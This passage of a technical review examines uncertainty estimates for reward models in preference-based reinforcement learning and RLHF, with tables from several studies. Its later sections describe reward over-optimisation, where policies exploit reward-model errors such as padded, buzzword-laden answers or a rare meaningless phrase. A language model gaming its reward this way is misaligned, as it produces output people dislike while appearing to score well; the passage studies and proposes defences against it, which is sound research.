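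These Ant results again come from four seeds and 100 episodes. One variant of UA-PbRL replaces the learned Beta prior with Beta(1, 1), and another maximises the average return instead of CVaR.

| Method | Mean reward | Worst tenth | Mean violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1,815 ± 96 | −3,092 ± 64 | 58.4 ± 4.9 |
| Risk-averse ensemble | −1,677 ± 70 | −2,592 ± 102 | 51.2 ± 5.6 |
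| UA-PbRL with a uniform prior | −2,061 ± 100 | −2,577 ± 114 | 44.4 ± 7.9 |
| UA-PbRL without risk aversion | −1,768 ± 44 | −2,635 ± 104 | 53.2 ± 6.6 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 ± 70 | −2,215 ± 99 | 21.8 ± 3.9 |

The full method had less than half the violations of either variant, and its lead in worst-tenth reward was several times the standard error, but its mean reward was lower than the ensemble's. In Swimmer, UA-PbRL had the lowest mean reward of all seven methods, −2,913, though the gap to the next lowest, −2,822, was within the noise. It also had the best worst-tenth reward and by far the fewest violations, 113.6 against 220.1 for the ensemble. As in Ant, it had less than half the violations of either variant, with 252.4 for the uniform prior and 230.8 for the version without risk aversion.

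This ablation is the best evidence for the learned prior. If the prior makes rewards more uncertain in the risky region, a risk-averse objective will make the policy avoid that region, and neither the prior nor the objective will have much effect alone. But the learned prior also changes the size of the rewards, which could also explain the result. It counts the comparisons twice, so it shrinks extreme rewards less than a uniform prior does, and the offline algorithm balances these rewards against a penalty of fixed weight for unfamiliar actions. A third variant could separate the two explanations by keeping each trajectory's prior mean but giving every trajectory the same concentration κ. If violations stayed near 22, the amount of evidence behind each trajectory would not have affected the result.

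Xu and colleagues also varied the share of outcomes, starting from the worst, that the objective averages over. Mean violations in Ant fell from 53.2 with all outcomes to 30.1 with the worst fifth, 21.8 with the worst tenth and 19.1 with the worst twentieth. This steady decline is good evidence that the risk-averse objective causes the avoidance. Worst-case reward was highest at one tenth, the value they use in their other experiments. Choosing the value this way requires running the policies in the environment, which a learner with a closed dataset cannot do.

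### Noise and scarcity in the same region

An agent might avoid the risky region because its movements there are unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty) or because few comparisons cover any one path through it (epistemic uncertainty about the reward). In all of these environments, the unpredictable movement also makes the comparisons scarce, so the tests fill only two of the four cells in this table.

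| | Many comparisons | Few comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable movement | Safe route | No test |
| Noisy movement | No test | Risky region |

A risk-averse agent given the exact true reward might still avoid the region, because noise alone can produce bad episodes. Avoidance is therefore not evidence that UA-PbRL has detected a lack of comparisons.

The baseline results partly address this objection. The risk-averse ensemble and the variant with a uniform prior also use a risk-averse objective under the same noise, yet both enter Ant's risky region about twice as often as the full method. UA-PbRL seems to do more than avoid noise, but the additional effect could still be a response to how rarely a state appears in the recordings, regardless of whether people have judged the segments that pass through it.

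Xu and colleagues also replied by repeating the gridworld experiment with the risky route winning 60%, 70% and 80% of comparisons. The gap in mean reward grew, as expected, since the sigmoid link implies gaps of 0.051, 0.106 and 0.173 per step. The difference in variance between the two regions stayed roughly the same. They conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from the offline dataset.

The test rules out the explanation that the learned variance measures how much the answers disagree. The variance of an answer is 0.24 when one side wins 60% of the time and 0.16 when it wins 80%, so a measure of disagreement should have fallen by a third. (A correct posterior for a well-judged segment would have become about 22% wider, because lopsided answers give less information about the size of a gap.) But "the offline dataset" includes both the noisy movements and the small number of comparisons,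 and neither changed between the three runs. The reply therefore separates label noise from the other two sources, but not those two from each other.

Changing the number of comparisons would be more informative. With ten times as many comparisons of the same segments, a posterior standard deviation should fall to about a third of its original value, while uncertainty about movement should not change. Researchers could also fill the empty cells directly, either by removing the noise from a region but keeping only a few recordings of it, or by comparing every noisy segment as often as the safe ones. Both changes are easy to make in a gridworld.

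### Choosing which recorded pairs to label

Simulation can also test whether uncertainty estimates help choose which pairs to label. If the estimates are good, labels for the most uncertain pairs should improve the reward model more than labels for random pairs. Shin and colleagues used this test in earlier work to compare ensembles with dropout. Researchers cannot choose new pairs to label once a dataset is closed, but the result still indicates whether a method's uncertainty is high where the reward model lacks information.

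They first looked for tasks on which the reward matters. They trained policies on 17 standard datasets with the true rewards, with a constant reward and with zero reward, and kept only the five tasks where policies trained with the uninformative rewards did clearly worse. In the medium-sized maze, for example, the policy scored 134.6 with the true rewards and 30.5 with a constant reward.

The next table gives policy scores on these five tasks, scaled so that 100 is the score with true rewards and 0 is the score of a random policy. The methods in the two active columns use disagreement to choose the pairs.

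| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

The ensemble did better than random selection of pairs on four of the five tasks. Random selection did best in merging traffic, so the claim in the paper's discussion that the ensemble won on all five is wrong. Dropout did worse than random selection on four tasks, and on all five when it chose pairs by information gain instead. This agrees with the earlier calculation that dropout's spread does not depend on the number of comparisons. Since it did worse than random selection, dropout probably assigns high uncertainty to the wrong pairs.

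The averages come from three seeds with no measure of spread, so any single row is weak evidence. In the kitchen task, information gain from the ensemble scored 158.8, but a score of 100 there is only 0.3 on the task's own scale. The simulated judge also never made a mistake, which favours active selection because it tends to choose close pairs, where a person's answers would be least reliable.

### Subspace inference against four other posteriors

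Zhou and Biyik ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 12 tasks and 12 seeds per task. Their simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model and made mistakes mostly on close pairs. Every method began with eight labelled pairs and received 60 more, either chosen by information gain or drawn at random from a pool of 150,000. They measured the log-likelihood each reward model assigned to the answers on 3,000 held-out pairs, and summarised each run by the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve.

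The reported significance tests compare the methods when each selects its own questions. The results with randomly chosen questions matter more for a closed dataset, and subtracting the reported differences gives subspace inference's lead in that case too.

| Subspace inference compared with | Lead with chosen pairs | Lead with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | 0.22 |
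| Laplace approximation | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| MCMC on the last layer | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Choosing the questions raised the ensemble's result by 0.12 but subspace inference's by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Subspace inference's advantage over an ensemble is therefore probably larger offline than the published comparison suggests. When both methods used chosen questions, subspace inference had no clear advantage over MCMC (p = 0.064), and its main attraction over MCMC is speed.

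The ensemble does worse partly because it has few members. In a separate test with three seeds, the final log-likelihood of ensembles rose from −0.518 with five members to −0.308 with 100, while subspace inference scored −0.220 with five samples and −0.255 with 100. Giving each option in a comparison a probability of 0.5 would score log 0.5, or −0.693, and dropout did worse than that at four of the seven sample sizes tested.

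The judge and the learner use the same sigmoid link here, so the likelihood is correct by construction. Zhou and Biyik also know roughly how many labels are wrong. They set the filter's noise variance to 0.07 to account for these errors, and found that performance was sensitive to this and the other two noise settings. The model overfitted after a few comparisons when the assumed noise was too low, and hardly learned when it was too high.

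They report that subspace inference had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), behind the ensemble that chose its questions. But single answers cannot test the width of a posterior, just as they cannot test κ in ICRM. Simulation allows a stricter test because the true reward differences are known. One could compute a 90% posterior interval for the difference in each of 1,000 pairs, count how many intervals contain the true difference, and repeat the count separately for pairs with few similar comparisons and pairs with many. Neither Zhou and Biyik nor Xu and colleagues report such a test, though it would most directly measure how well a posterior represents uncertainty.

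Better reward models did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from all five methods, with five seeds, and the policies scored about the same, equal to or slightly below those trained on true rewards. They averaged the sampled rewards before training, so the width of the posterior could not affect the policy. The mean rewards were therefore good enough for these tasks, but the experiment did not test whether using the uncertainty would have helped.

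### Labels that the reward model generates itself

Liu and colleagues use uncertainty to expand a small dataset. Their method, LEASE, trains an ensemble of three reward models on 100 labelled comparisons. It also trains a model to predict how the environment responds to actions, and uses it to generate new trajectories without interacting with the real environment. The reward models then label pairs of these trajectories. LEASE keeps a generated label only if the ensemble's average probability for the winner exceeds a threshold (0.85 or 0.95) and the standard deviation of the members' predictions is below a second threshold (0.05 or 0.08). It then trains the reward models on the original labels and the generated labels it kept.

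From a Bayesian point of view, the generated labels add no evidence about preferences, since they are derived from the original 100 answers. Suppose a reward model gives a pair a probability of 0.95. If 0.95 were used as a soft label, the gradient of the loss would be zero and training on the pair would change nothing. LEASE rounds the label to 1, so training increases the reward gap. The filter also removes pairs on which the ensemble disagrees, so the model trains more on pairs it already predicts with high confidence. Any benefit must come from making the reward model more consistent across similar trajectories. If a later step counted the generated labels as wins and losses, κ would grow with no new human judgments.

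The robot-hand tasks test this with labels from true rewards. The filter raised the share of generated labels that were correct from 85.4% to 87.4% on average. Over three seeds, the policies' average score rose from 59.4 to 61.5 with one offline algorithm and from about 67 to 71 with another. Using 2,000 real labels instead of 100 gave 63.0 and 70.1, respectively. Twenty times as many labels improved the score by only about three points, so these tasks leave little room for any method to show an advantage. Liu and colleagues similarly explain that 20 labels did almost as well as 100 because the rewards in these benchmarks are simple enough to learn from very few comparisons.

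The thresholds are a more serious problem. For a robot hand that twirls a pen, Liu and colleagues tried four combinations of thresholds with the first algorithm, and the policies scored 122.9, 125.8, 127.0 and 130.6. The 100 original labels alone gave 128.1, so only the combination they selected improved on using no generated labels. Their selected combination was also the only one that helped on a walking task with human labels, where the other three scored between 70 and 73, compared with 77.4 without generated labels. They found the right combination by running policies and measuring their true scores. Someone with only a closed dataset would have to guess, and on these two tasks most guesses would have made the policy worse.

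### What simulated judges leave out

Most of these simulated judges either make no mistakes or make random mistakes that are independent from pair to pair. A person may overlook the same fault in every clip, and collecting more of that person's answers does not correct the error. PSPL's simulated judge, whose mistaken weights are fixed, is closer to such a person, but none of the judges in this section has a persistent misunderstanding of the task.

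The judges based on true rewards also add up the reward over every step, which people may not do. Suppose one segment shows Ant starting 2 units from its goal and ending 4 away, and another shows it starting 6 away and ending 3 away, both at a steady pace. The average distances are 3 and 4.5, so a judge that sums Ant's reward prefers the first segment. A person might well prefer the second because the robot is getting closer to its goal. If people judge this way, fitting a reward model that assumes summed rewards to their answers will give wrong estimates, and the posterior will not reveal the error.

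Finally, a simulated judge has one set of preferences, while a real dataset may combine the answers of many people. If the 60% in the gridworlds came from a population in which 40% never prefer the risky route, a policy that follows the majority would always go against the preferences of that same 40%.

Failure with a simulated judge is more informative than success. Dropout did badly with judges that were consistent and had a single goal, and there is little reason to expect it to do better with people. UA-PbRL and subspace inference did well, which shows that they can work when the answers follow a simple rule. Only tests with human answers can show how much of the benefit remains when the answers don't follow such a rule.

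## Experiments with human preferences and language models

Tests with language models often involve few people, because an AI system labels the training pairs, grades the results, or both. The table shows where the labels came from in the main tests.

| Test | Training labels | Test labels or grades |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, simulated robots | People | Programmed rewards with added penalties |
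| Xu and colleagues, language models | People | GPT-4o |
| Hong and colleagues, RM-Bench | Largely AI systems | Not stated |
| Hong and colleagues, safety and moral dilemmas | Largely AI systems | People |
| Hong and colleagues, mathematics | Largely AI systems | A program that checks answers |
| *RewardUQ* | AI systems for UltraFeedback, largely AI systems for Skywork, not stated for Tulu 3 | Not stated |
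| Cercola and colleagues | PairRM, a reward model | PairRM |

### Walking and running robots

Xu and colleagues tested UA-PbRL on human comparisons of runs by two simulated robots, Walker and HalfCheetah. Each robot has a "replay" dataset, with runs by a partly trained agent, and an "expert" dataset, which mixes expert and weaker runs. The labels come from a public collection for the original tasks, which reward fast forward movement.

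Xu and colleagues then added random penalties to make the tasks risky. HalfCheetah loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step where its speed exceeds 4 for the replay data or 6 for the expert data. Walker loses 30 points with probability 0.1 at each step where its body tilts beyond an angle of 0.5. These penalties average 7 and 3 points per step over the limit. The human answers and learned rewards contain no information about the penalties, so a method can avoid them only if it avoids high speeds and steep angles for some other reason.

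The table shows averages over four seeds. The last column adds back the average penalty for the reported number of violations, to estimate the score on the original task.

| Dataset | Method | Mean reward | Worst tenth | Mean violations | Estimate without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, replay | Maximum likelihood | 449 | 223 | 46.3 | 588 |
| | Risk-averse ensemble | 518 | 407 | 10.7 | 550 |
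| | UA-PbRL | 679 | 659 | 0.0 | 679 |
| Walker, expert | Maximum likelihood | 426 | 270 | 55.5 | 593 |
| | Risk-averse ensemble | 919 | 601 | 12.4 | 956 |
| | UA-PbRL | 1,153 | 932 | 13.3 | 1,193 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | Maximum likelihood | 31 | −438 | 83.4 | 614 |
| | Risk-averse ensemble | 260 | 96 | 44.1 | 569 |
| | UA-PbRL | 384 | 177 | 17.1 | 503 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | Maximum likelihood | 553 | 134 | 105.5 | 1,292 |
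| | Risk-averse ensemble | 536 | 152 | 62.0 | 970 |
| | UA-PbRL | 551 | 184 | 49.0 | 894 |

On Walker, UA-PbRL leads in reward by many times the standard error, even if the penalties are ignored. The ensemble matched it only on violations in the expert data.

The HalfCheetah results depend on the penalties. On the expert data, all five methods tested had mean rewards between 530 and 553, and UA-PbRL's lead of 32 points in the worst tenth is smaller than its standard error of about 34. Without the penalties, UA-PbRL would probably have had the lowest score of the five on both HalfCheetah datasets. Its policy makes the cheetah run more slowly, which lowers its reward on the original task but also reduces its penalties. On the expert data, with a penalty of 7 points per step, these two effects nearly cancel in the comparison with maximum likelihood. A smaller penalty would have put UA-PbRL behind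 maximum likelihood.

Xu and colleagues attribute the caution to the rarity of high speeds and steep angles in the recordings, which makes the learned reward more uncertain there. They acknowledge that the method avoids such behaviour even where people may have preferred it. This is useful if rare behaviour is dangerous, but a drawback if it is better than the rest of the dataset. The paper does not report the variant with a uniform prior on these four datasets. The human data therefore support the method as a whole on Walker, but unlike with the ablations in Ant and Swimmer, we cannot tell from them whether the learned Beta prior contributed.

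### Fewer harmful answers

The language-model test of UA-PbRL used 10,000 human comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, with priority given to safety. Xu and colleagues trained TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B with UA-PbRL, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and distributional preference learning (DPL). Like UA-PbRL, DPL predicts a mean and variance for each reward, but it attributes the variance to differences between judges' aims. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers to 280 potentially harmful prompts with those of the model before training.

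| Method | Llama-3-8B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| UA-PbRL | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| DPL | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.3% | 53.2% |

UA-PbRL's lead over DPL amounts to about eight of the 280 prompts for Llama-3-8B and one for TinyLlama. The standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 4 points if we treat them as independent, so either lead could easily be due to chance. The leads over ordinary RLHF, 6.4 and 7.9 points, are more suggestive, but DPL and UA-PbRL both used a risk-averse objective and ordinary RLHF did not. The results fit the view that risk aversion helped with these prompts and that the source of the variance hardly mattered.

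Xu and colleagues argue that harmful answers are rare in the training data, so their rewards are uncertain and a cautious policy avoids them. This rarity was partly their own choice, because they selected the 10,000 comparisons to contain more safe answers than harmful ones. By the same reasoning, the method would avoid safe answers in a dataset where those were rare. In their published example, the model trained with ordinary RLHF explains how to falsify a passport, while the one trained with UA-PbRL declines and suggests asking on Quora or Reddit. All the test prompts were harmful requests like this one, so the win rates do not show whether the UA-PbRL model also refuses harmless requests.

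### Reward models that follow examples

ICRM takes examples of the desired preferences as part of its input and predicts a Beta distribution for each pair of responses. Hong and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They measured how often it chose the better response on RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety, code and mathematics.

| Reward model | Examples | Accuracy |
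|---|---|---|
| ICRM | 1 | 60.5% |
| ICRM | 8 | 67.6% |
| ICRM | 16 | 67.4% |
| ICRM | 64 | 70.8% |
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 0 | 70.2% |
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 64 | 67.8% |

ICRM clearly learns from the examples, whereas the standard reward model, which was not trained to use them, gets worse when they are added to its input. But ICRM's best result is only 0.6 points above the standard model without examples, with a standard deviation of 1.0 over four seeds. That result required 64 labelled pairs from the same domain. At every number of pairs used in its training, up to 16, ICRM scored below the standard model.

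The examples matter more when the user wants something unusual. When they favoured harmful or dishonest responses, ICRM followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of held-out pairs, which a fixed reward model cannot do. This shows that the predicted mean changes with the examples, but it does not test the concentration κ, because κ does not affect which response ICRM chooses.

Hong and colleagues also report a calibration error, which differs from ordinary calibration error. They reverse a fraction r of the examples and count the share of held-out pairs on which the model chooses the reversed answer. The error is the average gap between this share and r, for r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

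Suppose a model gave the reversed answer a probability of exactly r on every pair. At r = 0.3 it would never choose that answer, because 0.3 is below one half, so the gap would be 0.3. Averaged over the eleven values of r, its error would be 0.18. ICRM's best error in the table below is 0.10, so a model that switches its answer on some pairs can score better on this measure than one whose probabilities match the mixture.

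The ablation uses this measure on the human-labelled PKU-SafeRLHF data.

| Training objective | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with examples | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Beta without the KL penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta with a fixed KL weight of 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta with a KL weight of 0.1/N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Predicting a Beta distribution did not consistently help without the penalty, but the penalty made a clear difference. This fits the earlier result that only the penalty keeps the mean below 1 and κ finite. With a fixed weight of 0.1, the penalty has the same effect on the best mean as label smoothing with ε = 1/12, but Hong and colleagues do not include a Bradley–Terry model with smoothed labels. The ablation is therefore good evidence that regularisation helps, but it does not show whether a Beta distribution adds any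 further benefit.

### Mathematics training

In another experiment, Hong and colleagues used ICRM to train a policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics problems. ICRM received eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. They compared ICRM with a standard reward model and a program that checks the final answer. The table shows the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test.

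| Source of reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 37.2% |
| Answer checker | 50.4% |
| Standard reward model | 51.4% |
| ICRM with λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| ICRM with λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

The gain over the standard reward model appears at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.5. A lead of 2.4 points on 500 problems is 12 problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points before counting variation between training runs.

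Besides using a different objective, ICRM started from Qwen3-4B while the standard reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B, and only ICRM received the eight solved examples. A fairer comparison would start both models from Qwen3-4B and give both the examples, as the ablation on safety data did. Hong and colleagues also do not report training on utility without the evidence scores. So the experiment shows that ICRM can supply a usable reward for mathematics, but not that its uncertainty estimate improved the policy.

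### Four kinds of uncertainty compared

Most studies of reward uncertainty use one method and measure how well the final policy does. *RewardUQ* instead compares four methods directly:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which change all layers of the model at modest cost
- dropout before the last layer of a model trained with DPO
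- a Bayesian linear last layer with a Laplace approximation

The experiments start from either general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Models are trained with each method on UltraFeedback, and the training is repeated on two other preference datasets. All the trained models are tested on RewardBench.

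Each method gives every response a reward and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If a model gets T pairs right and F wrong, and is confident on Cᵀ of the former and Cᶠ of the latter, its score is

Cᵀ / (T + 0.2F) − Cᶠ / (F + 0.2T).

The score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes, but it can favour a model that is confident in every prediction. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 pairs right. The first is confident in all its predictions and scores 0.40. The second is confident in 40 of its correct predictions and 5 of its mistakes, and scores 0.34. The second ranks lower even though only 11% of its confident predictions are wrong, compared with 20% for the first. A third model, confident in 60 correct predictions and 5 mistakes, would score 0.58.

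*RewardUQ* also measures calibration in two ways. The expected calibration error groups pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the observed frequency. The second measure checks whether the observed frequency lies outside the predicted bounds. It penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have no error.

The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The model's size and starting weights mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than the two methods that retrain the deeper layers. This is consistent with the earlier point that last-layer posteriors treat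 the features as known and so depend on their quality.

For the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examines most closely, the expected calibration error stayed below 0.1 and the error of the bounds below 0.01. These figures do not show that the posteriors have the right width. The intervals extend two standard deviations to each side for the small-network ensemble and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian layer. If a posterior is Gaussian and correct, the wider interval contains the true reward 95% of the time and the narrower one only 38% of the time. The Bayesian layer was therefore tested only at the chosen scale of half a standard deviation, so a pessimistic objective that used its full standard deviation would rely on an untested quantity.

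The best starting models raise another problem for a Bayesian interpretation. A Skywork model's features already reflect millions of comparisons, but the Laplace approximation counts only those in the final training set. The width of the approximate posterior therefore measures only that set's evidence about the last layer's weights, not all the evidence supporting the reward.

*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to evaluate the quality of the uncertainty estimates separately from choices in policy training. Its results can help someone choose a method for detecting doubtful pairs, but they do not show which method would produce the best policy.

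### Choosing which responses to compare

Cercola and colleagues tested whether a last-layer Laplace approximation can pick informative comparisons. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and took prompts from a human-labelled dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The responses were new, so the human labels did not apply to them, and PairRM labelled the comparisons instead.

For each prompt, the method draws rewards from the posterior and takes the response with the highest draw. It then chooses a second response to compare with the first. One rule favours responses with a high predicted chance of being preferred, and another picks the response for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain. A parameter mixes the two rules. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, over three runs for the smaller budget and one run for the larger.

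| Choice of pairs | 1,400 comparisons | 3,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.561 ± 0.022 | 0.549 |
| Most uncertain rival | 0.596 ± 0.001 | 0.587 |
| Equal mixture | 0.597 ± 0.014 | 0.616 |
| Strongest rival | 0.593 ± 0.001 | 0.635 |

Choosing the pairs helped in every case, by about 3 points with the smaller budget and 4 to 9 with the larger one. But with 3,500 comparisons, the best of the three rules ignored uncertainty when picking the second response, and the worst picked it using only uncertainty. Uncertainty may still have contributed, because the posterior affects the choice of the first response, but much of the benefit could equally come from comparing strong responses with each other.

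The random baseline became slightly less accurate with two and a half times as much data, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. Cercola and colleagues did not test whether the better reward model led to a better policy.

### Ensembles and over-optimisation

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good response gets a reward of 8, a long one padded with bold text and buzzwords gets 20, and the average of the four is 9. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the good response −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Training therefore makes the good response less likely.

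Much of the early evidence used a second, stronger reward model in place of human judges. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace this evidence to Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that the scores of the learned reward and the stronger model diverge as policy training continues. In 2024, Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining an ensemble's rewards: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are pessimistic, reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year, but added that the members of an ensemble can share errors.

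Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are special or limiting cases of one formula for the reward that the policy should maximise:

−b log E[exp(−r/b)],

where the average is over the posterior for r. This is the lowest value an adversary could achieve by changing the posterior, if every unit of KL divergence from the original costs b. A very large b gives the mean, and b close to zero gives the minimum. For a Gaussian posterior the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b.

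The table shows the rules applied to an ensemble of ten, with b = 1. In the first case, eight members assign a response a reward of 3 and two assign it −1. In the second, all ten assign it 3.

| Rule | Two members disagree | All agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| The formula | 0.54 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 3.00 |

If people would give the response −1, every pessimistic rule helps in the first case but none helps in the second, because no way of combining the rewards can correct an error that all members share. Members that start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons can easily share errors. For instance, if longer responses usually won in the training data, every member may learn to overrate length.

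The variance rule can also overshoot. At b = 0.25 it gives the first response −3.49, lower than any member's reward, while the full formula gives −0.60. The variance is also hard to estimate, because with five members the typical error is about 71% of the true value. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the tunable multiple in the variance rule may be compensating for badly calibrated ensembles. Like LEASE's thresholds, this multiple is hard to tune with a closed dataset.

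As with CVaR, pessimism here needs a reason beyond the Bayesian posterior. A second derivation, which treats good behaviour as an observed event and averages over the posterior, gives the same formula with both signs reversed. For a Gaussian posterior, uncertainty then *raises* the reward by the variance divided by 2b. The paper is theoretical, so it does not test which rule works best.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines ensembles with a measure of annotator disagreement. It reports almost no safety violations with 10% to 30% Gaussian noise in the annotations, while the baselines' violations rose steadily. Because the noise was artificial and random, the test shows robustness to careless answers but does not cover errors that most annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses.

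### Calibration on held-out pairs

Held-out comparisons test the reward model's calibration only on behaviour like that in the dataset. A policy trained to maximise the learned reward behaves differently, shifting toward whatever the reward model overrates.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's responses contains a meaningless phrase that people dislike, but the reward model assigns a 99% probability that any response with the phrase is the better one. In a held-out set of 1,000 pairs, about two of the 2,000 responses contain the phrase. The reward model is badly wrong on those two pairs, but they add only about 0.002 to its calibration error, far too little to notice. If the policy generates 1,000 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, at least one response will contain the phrase 63% of the time, and that response will usually have the highest reward.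 Reinforcement learning can make the phrase even more common, until nearly every response has it.

The reward model is thus well calibrated on the held-out pairs but confidently wrong about most of the policy's outputs. A larger held-out set would help only if someone examined the rare cases separately, and that requires knowing which ones policy optimization will favor.

Pan and colleagues train a reward model to predict quantiles of the reward, then use a held-out set to choose intervals that contain, say, 90% of the observed rewards. This technique, called conformal prediction, requires no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution, but it does require a numerical reward for each held-out response, which comparisons alone do not supply. In their first theorem, they prove that the interval for a new response contains its reward with at least 90% probability, provided that the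 new response and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

But Pan and colleagues also write that as policies evolve, they inevitably generate responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Such responses are not exchangeable with the held-out ones, so the theorem does not cover them. Even without a distribution shift, the theorem guarantees coverage only on average, so intervals with 90% coverage overall could miss the true reward of every response that contains the phrase. A second theorem covers individual responses, but it assumes independent draws from one distribution and quantile estimates that converge to the true values.

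Pan and colleagues report that giving less weight to responses with wide intervals reduced over-optimisation on three preference datasets. This can work even if the intervals no longer contain the truth 90% of the time, because they can still widen on unfamiliar responses. The phrase is dangerous because the reward model scores it with high confidence, so its interval may be narrow.

The most direct way to test the reward model is to ask people about the trained policy's own behaviour, but a closed dataset rules this out. A partial substitute is to hold out a whole kind of behaviour instead of random pairs. With the HalfCheetah expert data, for example, one could train the reward model only on comparisons among the weaker runs, then test it on comparisons that include expert runs. If the posterior is useful, it should be wider for the expert runs, and its intervals should still be right at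 about their stated rate. A reward model that fails this test is a poor guide to new behaviour, but passing shows only that it can handle one known shift, and the policy may cause a different one.
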